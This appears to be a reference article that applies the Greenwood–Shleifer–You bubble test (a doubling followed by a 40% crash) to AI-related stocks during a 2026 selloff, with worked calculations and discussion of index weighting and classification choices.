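# Applying the Greenwood–Shleifer–You bubble test to AI stocks in 2026

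## The November 2026 claim that part of the AI bubble had burst

A stock-market bubble usually means a period when shares cost far more than the companies behind them are worth. The St. Louis Fed's *What Is an Economic Bubble?* (2026) defines it similarly and adds that it can be hard to tell whether a bubble is under way. Because a company's worth is always an estimate, *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2019) looks only at prices, using American industries going back to 1926. It picks out industries whose shares more than doubled within two years, then counts how many went on to fall by 40% or more. The two conditions, a run-up and then a crash, make up the Greenwood–Shleifer–You test, though this summary leaves out some of its rules.

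In November 2026, as shares in AI companies fell steeply, several writers declared that all or part of an AI bubble had burst. It is unconfirmed whether any of them used the test to reach that conclusion. The most likely to have done so is Mackintosh (2026), whose Wall Street Journal column of November 22, *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?*, compared the falls of 2026 with those of 2000. There is also no confirmed list of which segments (groups of AI-related companies in the same line of business, such as chips, memory or cloud computing) had met the paper's thresholds. The segment-by-segment application of the test to AI stocks is therefore this reference's own.

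### The selloff

American stock indexes peaked in early October, according to the Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox, quoted in Econbrowser's *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026). On October 29 Alphabet, the owner of Google, fell 12.6% in a day, a loss of more than $500 billion, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Stock Market Bloodbath Spikes Fears of AI Bubble Bursting*. Its search advertising had grown more slowly than predicted, as Landymore (2026) explained in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*. Shares plunged again on November 5, two days after the US midterm elections, on fears that Democrats would restrict the AI build-out. The World Socialist Web Site's *Wall Street plunge wipes off $3.2 trillion in market value* (2026) treats those fears as more a catalyst than a root cause. Then Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, amid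 a personal scandal. By November 17 the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks the chip industry, was down nearly 40% since October, according to Thompson (2026) in *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?*. That same week the technology-heavy Nasdaq lost 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. The selling continued even though Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the largest stock-market debut ever. Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, put much of the blame on high interest rates, with ten-year Treasury yields near 5% and the Federal Reserve still raising rates. Nvidia's shares soared on November 23, when the board reinstated Huang. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell much less than the chip makers and was 12% below its high, according to Mackintosh.

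### What the commentators measured

Mackintosh compared the fall in AI shares with the end of the dot-com boom, the surge in internet and technology shares in the late 1990s that is the standard modern example of a bubble that burst. If AI shares have fallen the way technology shares fell in 2000, it is awkward to call only one of the episodes a burst bubble. He took seven technology companies that were prominent in 2000 and still trade now, and compared how far each had dropped from its high in 2000 and in 2026. A simple average of his figures is 52% for 2000 and 51% for 2026. Six of the seven were down by more than 40% in 2026, against five in 2000. The wider market also behaved similarly. The S&P 500 lost almost 15% from its high by the end of 2000, and in both years investors moved money out of technology and into duller industries, which in 2000 meant utilities and consumer staples and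 in 2026 included health care.

The resemblance is striking, but the choice of companies exaggerates it. The list includes only companies that were on the market in both years, so it leaves out the dot-com firms that went bust, as well as Alphabet, which had not yet listed in 2000. Each fall is also measured from that company's own high. Because shares peak on different days, a group's fall from its joint high can never be larger than the average of its members' separate falls (weighted by each company's value at its peak), and it is usually smaller. Six companies falling by more than 40% therefore does not mean that the industry fell by 40%. A large fall also doesn't show how much a share rose beforehand, since a share can lose 60% without ever having doubled. Mackintosh himself pointed to a big difference in what came next. The dot-com bust led to a recession, which spread the damage to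 other sectors and brought a second deep selloff in 2001. In November 2026 nobody knew whether that would happen again.

The nearest thing to a claim about one part of the market came slightly earlier, on October 29. In *Asian AI bubble bursts*, the Marxist economist Roberts (2026) pointed to South Korea's KOSPI index, 41% below its June peak, and to the STAR50, a Chinese index that tracks AI and chip firms, 40% below its July high. Both falls are close to the crash threshold that Greenwood and colleagues use, but a 40% fall counts under their test only if a run-up came first. The KOSPI is also a national stock index that includes many companies besides chip makers, although chip makers weigh heavily in it, whereas Greenwood and colleagues studied industries in the United States and sectors abroad.

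Thompson reached the opposite conclusion after a fall of about the same size. With Nvidia and the chip index both down nearly 40%, he asked whether the AI bubble had just popped and began his reply with "No!" So commentators in November did not agree that a 40% drop is enough to show that a bubble has burst.

Others based their arguments on the companies' businesses. On November 16 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of large language models, wrote in *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026) that the bubble seemed to have finally popped. He gave two main reasons: Nvidia was unlikely to keep funding much of the industry through computing deals and investments in startups, and the companies that build language models still struggled to make a profit because they had no technical advantage that rivals could not copy. A week later the economist Paul Krugman, in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*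 (Krugman, 2026), compared AI shares to the cartoon coyote who runs off a cliff and falls only after looking down. He said he was less confident than he had been in 2005 about the American housing bubble, because AI is a radically new technology and past patterns might not hold for it, though he thought they probably would.

Judging by valuation rather than share prices leads to a different date. Rogelberg (2026) reported in March 2026 that John Higgins, chief markets economist at the research firm Capital Economics, thought the AI stock bubble had already burst. The indexes did not peak until about six months later. Higgins seems to have been judging by how expensive shares were relative to profits, which can fall while prices rise if profits grow faster. Even in November, the valuation evidence was mixed. Econbrowser showed that the forward price-earnings ratio (price divided by expected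 profit) was well down for the "Magnificent Seven", a group of very large American technology companies, but that the S&P 500's CAPE was still very high. CAPE, Robert Shiller's ratio of share prices to ten-year average inflation-adjusted earnings, measures how expensive the whole market is.

Some people were still unsure whether there was a bubble at all. Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, had no doubt. According to Landymore, he pointed to spending on AI infrastructure, which some estimates put as high as $800 billion a year. Owen Lamont of the investment firm Acadian put the odds of a bubble at 70%, having said "not yet" in January. He uses a checklist of four warning signs, and *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026) highlights one important sign, that the "smart money" was getting out of stocks. *Academics Say AI Bubble May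 Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a higher estimate, 97% for September 2026, from economists at Cambridge and London Business School. They had language models score 170 years of articles from *The Economist* for signs of speculation, a method that gives 94% for the run-up to the dot-com crash.

The idea that a bubble can burst in parts has better support in private funding data than in anything these writers said about shares. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies, groups them by theme and totals the money each theme raised per year. Funding fell by more than half in 14 of the 84 possible year-on-year comparisons. Computer vision funding fell 67% in the two years after its 2020 peak, and business-automation AI funding fell 86% after 2021. By contrast, the largest annual fall in global private AI investment since 2013 was 22%,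 in 2022. Investors mostly moved from one AI theme to another. Venture-capital rounds have no daily price, so a test built on share prices cannot be applied to them. The funding data still give a reason to examine AI by segment, since an average across all of AI would have hidden these collapses.

### Fama's challenge

Probably none of these yardsticks would satisfy Eugene Fama, the University of Chicago economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize for work on asset prices. Fama is best known for the view that share prices already reflect the information available to investors. He defines a bubble as an irrational strong rise in price that implies a predictable strong decline. His definition requires a forecast, which is much harder to supply after the event than the estimate of an asset's worth required by the St. Louis Fed definition. Shares sometimes fall by half, and someone has always warned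 of it. The Cambridge and London team found in their archive that financial journalists give warnings constantly and that many prove overblown. To persuade Fama, a critic would need a rule that anyone could have applied before the fall to every industry, including those whose shares soared and stayed up. In 2016 Fama asked for such a systematic way to identify a bubble.

*Bubbles for Fama* is a reply, as its title suggests. The three economists first circulated it as a working paper in 2017. They fixed a rule based on past prices, ran it over American industry returns from 1926 to 2014 and foreign sector returns from 1985 to 2014, and looked at what happened next. (A return is what an investor gains over a period, counting both the change in price and any dividends, as a percentage of the starting price. A return of 100% doubles the money.)

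Greenwood and colleagues found, as Fama had argued, that a sharp rise in an industry's shares does not on average lead to unusually low returns afterward. But they also found that it makes a crash substantially more likely. Both can be true because gains in some industries offset crashes in others. Suppose two industries double, and over the next two years one loses 40% while the other gains 60%. The average return is 10%, even though half of the industries crashed. An investor who sold both at the top of the run-up would have avoided the 40% loss but also missed the 60% gain.

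To do better, an investor needs to tell in advance which price run-ups will end in a crash. *Bubbles for Fama* finds that share volatility, turnover, new stock issuance and the path of the price on the way up help predict this. Investors could have used some of these signs to time their exit and earn superior returns. This part of the paper bears most directly on Fama's word "predictable". The paper treats the 40% fall as the outcome to be forecast, which is different from using it in November 2026 as proof that a bubble has burst.

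### Drawdowns, weights and the market

A drawdown is the percentage fall from a previous high, while the run-up is measured from the starting price. If an industry's stocks double from 100 to 200 and then have a 40% drawdown, they fall to 120. Anyone who bought at the start is still 20% ahead, and only those who bought above 120 have lost money.

Percentages are also safer to use than the headline dollar totals. For November 5, the Times of Oman's *AI investment fears wipe out $2.5 trillion from US markets* (2026) and the World Socialist Web Site differ by $700 billion. *Greatest loss of wealth in history raises AI doubts* (Patrick, 2026), from Australia, put the loss at $3.6 trillion, possibly in Australian dollars. Once the index is fixed, a percentage drawdown can be calculated without choosing a currency or deciding which companies to include.

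Defining the index requires choosing how much weight to give each company. In a value-weighted average, each company counts in proportion to its market value. Suppose an industry has one company worth $900 billion that falls 10% and another worth $100 billion that falls 60%. The simple average fall is 35%, but the value-weighted fall is 15%, because the company that fell less makes up 90% of the total value. AI segments tend to have one or two giants and many smaller firms, so the weighting can determine whether a segment's fall reaches 40%.

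A net-of-market return is an industry's return minus that of the whole stock market over the same period. It distinguishes a rise specific to the industry from a general rise in stocks. If chip shares return 110% over two years while the market returns 40%, their net-of-market return is 70%. Those shares would meet the short version's requirement of a doubling but fail the paper's run-up condition, which requires both the raw and net-of-market returns to reach 100%.

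## The test's rules and how to calculate it

The test uses the monthly returns of an industry and of the whole stock market. The run-up condition is met if the industry's shares have risen enough by a given month-end, and the crash condition is met if they then collapse within two years. Because the run-up condition uses only past returns, an investor could have checked it at the time, as Fama's challenge requires.

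### The run-up condition

Greenwood and colleagues sort American companies into 48 standard industries. They ignore any industry with fewer than ten companies, because they want run-ups that enough firms took part in. (Sorting AI companies into industries is harder.) Each month they combine the companies' returns into one value-weighted figure:

Industry return = the sum, over all companies, of (the company's share of the industry's market value at the start of the month × the company's return during the month)

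With these weights, one very large company can push an industry's return over the threshold. But in the run-ups the economists found, an average of 61% of the firms' stocks had at least doubled.

The mix of companies in an industry changes as firms list, merge and fail. Greenwood, Shleifer and You include newly listed firms because these have played an important part in past bubbles. Kenneth French publishes free monthly industry returns that have a 97.6% correlation with theirs, so his are a good substitute for most purposes. They are a weaker substitute in a year when a very large company has just gone public, because French assigns companies to industries only once a year, in June.

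The next step is to compound the latest 24 monthly returns, written here as r1 to r24:

Two-year return = (1 + r1) × (1 + r2) × … × (1 + r24) − 1

Adding the monthly returns instead of compounding them gives the wrong answer. An industry that gains 3% every month for two years has returned 103%, but its monthly returns sum to 72%.

The two-year return must be at least 100%. The economists chose this threshold to fit the idea, shared by Fama and others, that a bubble starts with a large rise in price. It also catches most of the episodes that historians have called bubbles, such as utilities in 1929 and internet shares in the late 1990s. American industries had only 40 rises this large between 1928 and 2012. The average one was a 5.5 standard deviation event, based on the volatility of the industry's returns in the year before the run-up began. A threshold of 75% would have produced 77 run-ups,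 and a threshold of 125% only 21. Greenwood and colleagues concede in the conclusion to their October 2017 revision that choices such as the two-year period and the 100% threshold are "somewhat arbitrary".

The industry must also have beaten the market by 100 percentage points:

Net-of-market return = industry's two-year return − market's two-year return

Together, the raw and net requirements mean that an industry must return at least 100% plus the market's return if the market has risen, or at least 100% if the market has fallen. For example, if the market is up 40%, the industry needs a return of at least 140%.

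Greenwood, Shleifer and You say they require both the raw return and the return net of the market to reach 100% so that they don't flag an industry whose return was modest or flat while the market did badly. This is an argument for the raw requirement. An industry that gains 75% while the market loses 25% is 100 points ahead, but its shares have not doubled. (An industry with a flat return could meet the net requirement only if the market had lost everything.) The net requirement matters in booms, when an industry can double just by keeping up with the market. The whole American market has returned more than 100% over two years in only three episodes since 1925.

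Finally, the industry needs a minimum raw return over five years, which screens out industries that are only recovering from a slump. The journal's in-press version of October 2018 doesn't make clear whether the economists applied a minimum of 50% or 100%. Its main text gives 50%, as it has since the draft that Greenwood and colleagues circulated in November 2016, but the notes to its tables of run-ups give 100%, as do Greenwood's slides from September 2018. The choice probably matters little, since Greenwood and colleagues note on the slides that this screen is not important for their results.

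If an industry's five-year return is between 50% and 100%, the test's result depends on which minimum is used, and anyone who reports it should give the result under each. An industry that has exactly doubled in two years misses the 50% minimum only if its shares lost more than a quarter of their value in the three years before that, but it misses the 100% minimum if they lost anything at all. For an industry that has risen 160% in two years, the earlier loss would have to exceed 42% to miss the lower minimum and 23% to miss the higher one.

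The identification date is the first month-end at which the industry meets all of these requirements. Greenwood and colleagues then allow no new run-up in the same industry until two years later. Without this rule, one long boom would produce a new run-up nearly every month. Software companies, for example, qualified in March 1999, and the two years to September 1999 would also have qualified, but only the first case counts. The rule appears in the October 2017 revision of the paper but not in the February 2017 working paper.

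An industry can return to the list once the two years are up. Healthcare qualified in April 1978 and again in April 1980, the earliest month possible. The second entry requires a return of at least 100% since April 1978, but according to the paper's table, Healthcare returned 70% in the 24 months after its first entry. A window that starts a month earlier or later might explain the gap. Anyone reproducing the list should expect a few such mismatches. The economists' count also changed, from 41 run-ups in the November 2016 draft to 40 in later versions.

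### The crash condition

For the crash condition, set the industry's total return index (an index that assumes investors reinvest their dividends) to 1 on the identification date and update it with each monthly return. Then calculate the drawdown at every later month-end:

Drawdown = 1 − (index now ÷ highest index since the identification date)

The industry has crashed if, at any month-end in the next 24 months, it is down at least 40% from its high since the identification date. That date counts as a possible high. For example, coal companies qualified in June 2008, never rose further and fell 74%.

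The 40% drawdown must both start and reach its low within two years of the identification date. Greenwood and colleagues let it start from any high in that window, a rule that on its own might allow the fall to reach 40% later. The limit on the low comes from an example elsewhere in the paper, where an industry loses 20% a year for the four years after its run-up and is counted as one that did not crash. That industry would be down 36% after two years and 59% after four.

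The economists chose a short window to make the test hard to pass. With a short window, they can't name a potential bubble in 1996 and claim they were right when the crash comes in 2000. They accept that they will also miss slow declines like the one in their example.

Greenwood and colleagues chose 40% because it picks out many episodes that historians already regard as burst bubbles, along with a few less familiar ones. The exact definition seems not to matter much, since they report that the many other ways to identify a crash all sort the run-ups similarly. One alternative they mention comes from the economists Frederic Mishkin and Eugene White, who looked for market declines of 20% over periods ranging from a day to a year. The fall does not have to be sudden, but in 17 of the 21 crashes the industry lost at least 20% in a single month.

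The test compares an industry with the market when measuring the run-up, but the 40% fall that defines a crash is absolute. An industry that loses 45% while the market loses 35% has crashed, even though it did only a little worse than the market. But an industry that loses 35% while the market gains 10% has not crashed under this rule.

Because a crash can be measured from any high in the window, an industry can also crash and still leave investors with a profit. Precious-metals stocks qualified in December 1979 and more than doubled again over the next nine months. They then fell 48%, which counts as a crash. Two years after qualifying, they were still 9% above their level on the qualifying date.

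A German case from the paper's international data is more extreme. The economists first observed the run-up in March 1998, and shares peaked 23 months later at 107% above their March 1998 level. They were still up 81% at the end of the two-year window, so they fell only about 13% in the final month. But the table lists a drawdown of 48% within the two years. The shares must therefore have fallen 48% before the final peak, then recovered and reached a new high, so a boom can continue after a 40% drawdown.

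For sectors outside the United States, the economists subtract the local stock market's return from the sector's return, measuring both in dollars so that they don't mistake high inflation for a bubble. South Korean memory makers would therefore need to beat the South Korean market, rather than the American one, by 100 percentage points.

### A worked example

Suppose an industry's index was 90 five years ago and 100 two years ago, and is now 260. The stock market has gained 40% over the last two years.

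The two-year raw return is 260 ÷ 100 − 1, or 160%. Subtracting the market's 40% leaves a net-of-market return of 120%. The five-year return is 260 ÷ 90 − 1, or 189%, which exceeds both versions of the five-year minimum. The industry therefore meets the run-up condition. If this is the first month-end at which it has done so, today is the identification date.

The index keeps rising for six months, then turns.

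| Months since identification | Index | Highest index so far | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 260 | 0% |
| 6 | 338 | 338 | 0% |
| 10 | 250 | 338 | 26% |
| 14 | 195 | 338 | 42% |

The drawdown passes 40% once the index drops below about 203. The industry has crashed by month 14, well within the two-year window, so it meets both parts of the test. The index is still 95% above its level at the start of the run-up. Someone who bought on the identification date has lost 25%, and only someone who bought at the peak has lost the full 42%.

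The rise in this example is close to a typical one. The average run-up in Greenwood and colleagues' paper had a raw return of 157% and a net-of-market return of 112% on its identification date. Industries that later crashed peaked an average of six months after that date, at prices 30% higher, as in this example. The average crash was 60%, deeper than the one here.

A second industry that gained 120% in the same market would have a net-of-market return of only 80%, so it would meet the short version's run-up requirement but not the paper's. If its shares then lost half their value, a columnist using the short version could say that a bubble had burst, but the economists would not have listed the industry at all. It would qualify only under a lower threshold, such as 75%, and run-ups of that size ended in a crash less often.

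### What the short version leaves out

The short version keeps the two most memorable numbers and omits most of the rules that go with them. Most of these omissions make it easier to find a burst bubble.

| Rule missing from the short version | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Net-of-market return of 100% | More run-ups in a rising market, with earlier identification dates |
| Minimum five-year return | More run-ups, from industries recovering after a slump |
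| At least ten companies | More run-ups and more crashes, because single shares swing more than groups |
| Value-weighting | Either way, depending on how the largest companies did |
| Highs count only from the identification date | More crashes, because falls from earlier highs count too |
| Two-year limit on the crash | More crashes, because the industry has longer to fall |
| No new run-up for two years | More run-ups, because one boom can count several times |
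| Fall measured from any later high | Fewer crashes, if people measure from the identification date instead |

Leaving out the net-of-market return probably has the largest effect in a bull market. The short version then admits industries such as the second one above, and it also starts the two-year window sooner. The first industry's index would have doubled some months before it was also 100 percentage points ahead of the market. If the short version identified it four months before the full test did, the window would also close four months earlier and miss a crash 22 months after the full test's date. Dropping the rule can therefore occasionally remove a crash from the count as well as add one.

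The 40 run-ups in Greenwood and colleagues' main sample, and the crash rate of about one half that people usually quote from it, come from industries that met both requirements. Someone who selects an industry using the short version, which leaves out the market, cannot assume that the same odds apply. Leaving out the market is not unreasonable in itself, since Greenwood and colleagues also identified run-ups from raw returns alone and report similar results.

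The last row of the table conflicts with the others. "Up 100%, then down 40%" can suggest a 40% fall from the level at which the industry first qualified. On that measure, the index in the worked example falls from 260 to 195, a 25% loss that does not count as a crash. Precious metals in 1979 would not count as a crash either.

More careful summaries also omit part of the crash rule. CXO Advisory's *Equity Industry/Sector Price Run-ups and Future Returns* (2024), a review on an investment-research site, keeps the net-of-market return and the 50% five-year minimum, but gives the crash as a 40% drawdown within a two-year interval without tying that interval to the identification date. The economists use almost the same shorthand in their introduction. A reader who relied on this wording could pair a run-up from one period with a fall from another.

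### Errors of calculation and dating

The most likely data mistake during a selloff is to use daily prices. "Bubbles for Fama" uses monthly returns, so its index has no values between month-ends. Suppose the industry in the worked example falls from 338 to 200 in the middle of a month and recovers to 215 by the end of it. The daily drawdown is 41%, but the month-end drawdown is 36%, so the industry has not crashed under the paper's rule. The largest drawdown in daily data is always at least as deep as in monthly data, because every month-end close is also a daily close. Intraday lows can make it deeper still. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index's fall of nearly 40% by November 17 is a mid-month figure, so applying the rule requires the value at the end of November.

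Dividends are a second source of error. The paper's "price run-ups" are measured with total returns, which include dividends. The index levels in news reports usually leave dividends out, so they slightly understate rises and overstate falls. If a price index has gained 97% over two years and its companies pay dividends of 1% a year, the total return is about 101%, which meets the raw requirement. With the same dividends, a price decline of 40.3% over a year is a total loss of about 39.7%, which does not count as a crash. AI companies tend to pay small dividends, so the difference will matter only in close cases.

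Mixing the two kinds of index is worse. Suppose an industry's total return is 141% and the market's price index has gained 38%. The difference is 103%, a pass. But if the market returned 42% with dividends included, the difference is only 99%, a fail.

The paper's figures show that the economists subtract the market's return from the industry's. In the two years after identification, the industries that crashed returned −42% on average and the market returned −13%, and the table gives the net return as −29%. Some analysts instead divide the industry's index by the market's, as charts of relative performance often do. After a large rise, this gives a much lower number. In the worked example, it gives 260 ÷ 140 − 1, or 86%, and the industry would fail the test.

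Growth in an industry's total market value is also a poor measure of its return. If an industry is worth $1 trillion and a new company worth $500 billion joins the stock market, the industry's total value rises by 50% even if shareholders gain nothing. Mergers and sales of new shares distort the total in similar ways. A value-weighted return avoids this because it uses market values only to weight each company's return.

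Dating errors can change the verdict more than any of these. A high counts only if it comes on or after the identification date, and a boom can peak before then. For example, an industry index might stand at 240, up 92% from 125 two years earlier, which is too small a gain to qualify. Four months later the index has slipped to 210, but its level two years earlier is now only 100, so the gain is 110%. If the market has returned 5% over the same two years, the industry is 105 percentage points ahead of it and qualifies for the first time. The index then drops to 135. That is 44% below 240 but only 36% below 210, the highest level since identification, so the industry has not crashed. The KOSPI was 41% below its June peak in late October 2026, but whether that counts as a crash depends on the identification date.

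The opposite mistake is to count a fall that comes too late. If an industry first qualified in March 2024, its window closed in March 2026, and a collapse that autumn does not count toward that run-up. The collapse could still count toward a second run-up if the industry had qualified again before it. The industry could do so from March 2026 if it had again returned 100%, both raw and net of the market, over the previous two years. It would then have a new identification date and another two years in which to crash.

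An industry that qualified recently may not have a final result yet. The test counts a crash as soon as the industry's month-end drawdown reaches 40%, but if that doesn't happen, the result isn't final until the full two years have passed. An industry that qualified in January 2026 and was down 30% by November might not have a final result until January 2028. Greenwood, Shleifer and You had returns only through March 2014, so they stopped looking for new run-ups in March 2012 to give every industry on their list two full years in which to crash.

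## Which stocks count as an AI industry

The test applies to industries, but no standard classification has an artificial intelligence industry. Companies that make AI chips, rent out computing power, write software or supply electricity to data centers belong to different industries, and several of the largest earn most of their money outside AI. Anyone who applies the test to AI therefore has to choose which companies to include, and that choice can change the result.

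### Industries fixed in advance

Greenwood and colleagues used an existing list of 48 industries, devised by Eugene Fama and Kenneth French, so they didn't have to choose which stocks belonged in each industry. A company's place on the list depends on its SIC code, a four-digit number for its main line of business. Each company has only one code, however many businesses it runs. Amazon, which owns the largest cloud-computing business, has the code for catalog and mail-order retailing.

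For other countries, the economists used the eleven broad sectors of GICS, a classification popular with professional investors, so that even a small stock market would have enough companies in each. GICS divides each sector into progressively narrower categories. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *An Overview of GICS and S&P U.S. Sector & Select Industry Indices* (2026) gives the example of Nvidia, which belongs to the information technology sector and, within it, the semiconductors and semiconductor equipment group. The economists used only the sector level, so in South Korea their test would cover all technology companies together, not memory makers alone.

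"Bubbles for Fama" acknowledges in a footnote that bubbles often form around new industries, and that a classification drawn up in advance is unlikely to match a particular bubble's theme exactly. Its results list the dot-com boom as four separate run-ups, in software, computer hardware, electronic equipment (which includes chips), and measuring and control equipment. They split the 1929 boom among cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities.

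The economists chose not to merge each set into one episode because merging requires hindsight, which would make the data less useful for prediction. Instead, they adjust their statistics to account for the relationship between run-ups in the same year. The same approach suits AI. If chips, hardware and software each met the test in 2026, they would be three entries on the list but much weaker evidence than three unrelated crashes.

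Greenwood and colleagues also tried other classifications and report that the precise scheme is not important for their results. Small differences tend to cancel out in an average over 40 run-ups. They can matter more for a single industry, because one that has fallen by 38% on one definition and 42% on another meets the paper's 40% threshold for a crash only on the second.

### The choices in 2026

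The most faithful option is to use the chips, hardware and software portfolios in Fama and French's *Data Library*, which also provides a market return to subtract from theirs. That market return covers only companies incorporated in the United States, and Greenwood, Shleifer and You restrict their industries to the same types of share. This excludes Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, and the Dutch equipment maker ASML, even though both trade in New York.

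These portfolios have practical drawbacks. "Chips" is French's short name for electronic equipment, so the portfolio holds more than chip makers. Stocks are sorted into portfolios only once a year, in June, so a company that listed in the fall of 2026, such as Anthropic, would not enter until July 2027. Fama and French's *Detail for 38 Industry Portfolios* gives returns only up to September 2026, just before the selloff.

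For a current reading, the closest substitute is probably an index of American chip companies that doesn't cap any one company's weight. MSCI publishes one. It had 19 members in July 2025, which meets the paper's ten-company minimum, but it leaves out small companies.

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index is the one that journalists quote. According to Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index* (2026), it holds the 30 largest chip and chip-equipment companies with a US listing, including foreign ones. Each quarterly reset caps the largest company at 12% of the index, the second at 10%, the third at 8% and each of the others at 4%. Until April 2024 the cap on the largest was 8%, so a five-year return to 2026 covers periods with different weighting rules.

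The test covers an industry as a whole, and a capped index measures something slightly different because it limits the weight of the largest companies. Caps still make sense for investors. Chapman (2026) explains in *35/20 Vision* that S&P caps some of its sector indexes to keep them diversified when a few very large companies dominate.

AI indexes, and the thematic funds that track them, come closer to what people mean by "AI stocks" because they can include companies from different industries. Someone still has to decide which companies belong. Solactive's *Ordinary Adjustment* (2025) lists the ten members of an AI chip index from November 2025. They include Nvidia and Broadcom, but also Texas Instruments, which is better known for the simpler chips in cars and factory machines. One of Nasdaq's AI indexes, the Nasdaq CTA Artificial Intelligence and Robotics Index, covers robotics as well.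 Funds deduct fees, so they return slightly less than the shares they hold.

A hand-picked basket is sometimes the only option, because no official industry consists of companies that rent out AI chips or of power companies that supply data centers. A basket can match such a segment exactly, but it is also the easiest choice to manipulate to get a desired result.

Using the whole technology sector would avoid these decisions, but an average across chips, software and hardware could hide a boom in one and a slump in another. Nasdaq Dorsey Wright's *Semis Take Over Tech* (2026) reports that chips made up just under half of the American technology sector in May 2026, more than double their share when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Software and hardware lost the most share.

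### How much Nvidia counts

Nvidia dominates any value-weighted portfolio of American chip companies. At the end of July 2025, it made up 60% of the US chip index from MSCI (2025). Broadcom made up another 18%, and the other 17 companies made up the remaining 22%.

Nvidia's share has since shrunk because other chip makers grew faster. Nvidia was 53% of the developed-country chip index from MSCI (2025) in June 2025 and about 38% by mid-2026, going by the market values that MSCI gives, even though its own value rose from $3.9 trillion to $5.1 trillion. The rest of the index more than doubled in value, partly because more companies joined. An index limited to American companies would give Nvidia a somewhat larger share, probably above 40%, because it would leave out ASML and other foreign firms. Nvidia was only 31% of the global chip index from MSCI (2026) in May, because that index also includes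 TSMC and South Korea's SK Hynix.

Caps on index weights reduce Nvidia's share much further. In July, Nvidia made up 6.7% of a capped global index from MSCI (2026), less than the memory maker Micron at 8.7%, although Nvidia was worth about five times as much. Weights can also differ widely between indexes from the same provider. MarketVector's *Components* lists Nvidia at 19% of one chip index and 9% of another.

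The table shows how far each index would drop if Nvidia lost 40% and every other share stayed where it was.

| Chip index | Nvidia's weight | Fall in the index |
|---|---|---|
| MSCI, US companies, July 2025 | 60% | 24% |
| MSCI, developed countries, mid-2026 | 38% | 15% |
| MSCI, worldwide, May 2026 | 31% | 12% |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, at the 12% cap | 12% | 5% |
| MSCI, worldwide with caps, July 2026 | 7% | 3% |

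In a real selloff the other shares fall too, and the weights can then decide whether an industry has crashed. Suppose Nvidia loses 30% and all other chip makers lose 45%. A portfolio with 40% in Nvidia falls 39%, which is not a crash, but a capped index with 12% in Nvidia falls 43%, which counts as one. If Nvidia lost 45% and the others 30%, the capped index would fall less than the portfolio.

A capped index can also misstate the run-up. It understates the industry's rise when Nvidia leads and overstates it when the other companies lead, as they did between mid-2025 and mid-2026. A reading from the Philadelphia index is good evidence when it is far from a threshold, but within a few points of one, the test has to use the value-weighted figure.

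### Choosing the basket after the fall

Suppose twenty AI companies of equal size peak on the same day and then lose between 5% and 62%, in even steps. Together they fall 33.5%, which does not count as a crash. The ten that do worst fall 48.5%. Anyone who picks those ten in November and calls them, say, "speculative AI" has a group that is large enough for the test and easily meets the crash condition. A defender of AI shares could equally pick the other ten, which fall only 18.5%.

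Choosing stocks in hindsight can also create the run-up. The value of Micron's freely traded shares rose from $122 billion in July 2025 to $1.09 trillion ten months later. Someone listing the leading AI companies in 2024 might well have left Micron out, but almost nobody would in 2026. Applying a 2026 list to earlier years therefore includes companies that were chosen partly because their shares soared. Thematic indexes can have the same flaw, since a provider may launch one after a boom has begun and calculate what it would have returned in earlier years. MSCI warns in its factsheets that back-tested results often differ materially from actual ones.

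Dividing an industry into ever smaller groups is another way to find a crash, but the ten-company minimum limits this. Memory, for example, has only a handful of large producers, so American memory makers probably wouldn't qualify as an industry.

It is best to use industry groups defined before the boom for another purpose, such as the Fama–French industries. If a hand-picked basket is necessary, its stocks should come from a list published before the identification date and should include any that later failed or merged. Anyone who tries several baskets should report them all, including those that did not pass.

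### AI companies inside the benchmark

The market that an industry has to beat by 100 percentage points includes the industry itself. When the industry is small this hardly matters, whereas a very large industry pulls up the return that it has to beat. For shares bought at the start of the two years and simply held:

Net-of-market return = (1 − w) × (industry's return − return of the rest of the market)

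Here w is the industry's share of total market value at the start. An industry that makes up 2% of the market must beat the rest of the market by 102 percentage points, compared with 122 points at 18% and 167 at 40%. If the rest of the market returns 20%, the industry must return 122%, 142% or 187% respectively.

The first two weights are actual figures. Cameron Dawson of the investment firm NewEdge Wealth, quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Semiconductor Exposure in S&P 500 Hits 18%* (2026), said chip stocks rose from 2% of the S&P 500 to 18% in ten years, more than double their weight at the height of the dot-com boom. Nvidia alone made up about 8% of the index by September 2026, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia's 8% Grip on the S&P 500* (2026). The paper's market is broader than the S&P 500, so these weights are slightly lower in it.

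The problem depends on an industry's weight in the market at the start of the run-up, so it is milder for a run-up that began in 2024, when chips were probably a smaller part of the market. It would be worst for one that began in 2026. Dividing AI into segments doesn't remove the problem, because the market return that chip makers have to beat still includes the gains of cloud and software companies. The hurdle is probably even higher in South Korea, where the benchmark is the local market and chip makers are a large part of it.

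This bias understates the lead of an industry that is ahead of the market, so an industry that passes against the whole market would also pass against the rest of it. A narrow failure is less convincing, so the return against the rest of the market is worth reporting too. It can't replace the return against the whole market, because the paper's crash rates come from industries that beat the whole market. The bias doesn't affect the crash condition.

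### Why one company's fall is not enough

Nvidia can fall 40% without the chip industry crashing. If the other stocks in a portfolio don't move, Nvidia has to lose two-thirds of its value to lower the portfolio by 40% when its weight is 60%, and all of its value when its weight is 40%. At the Philadelphia index's 12% cap, even losing all its value would lower the index by only 12%.

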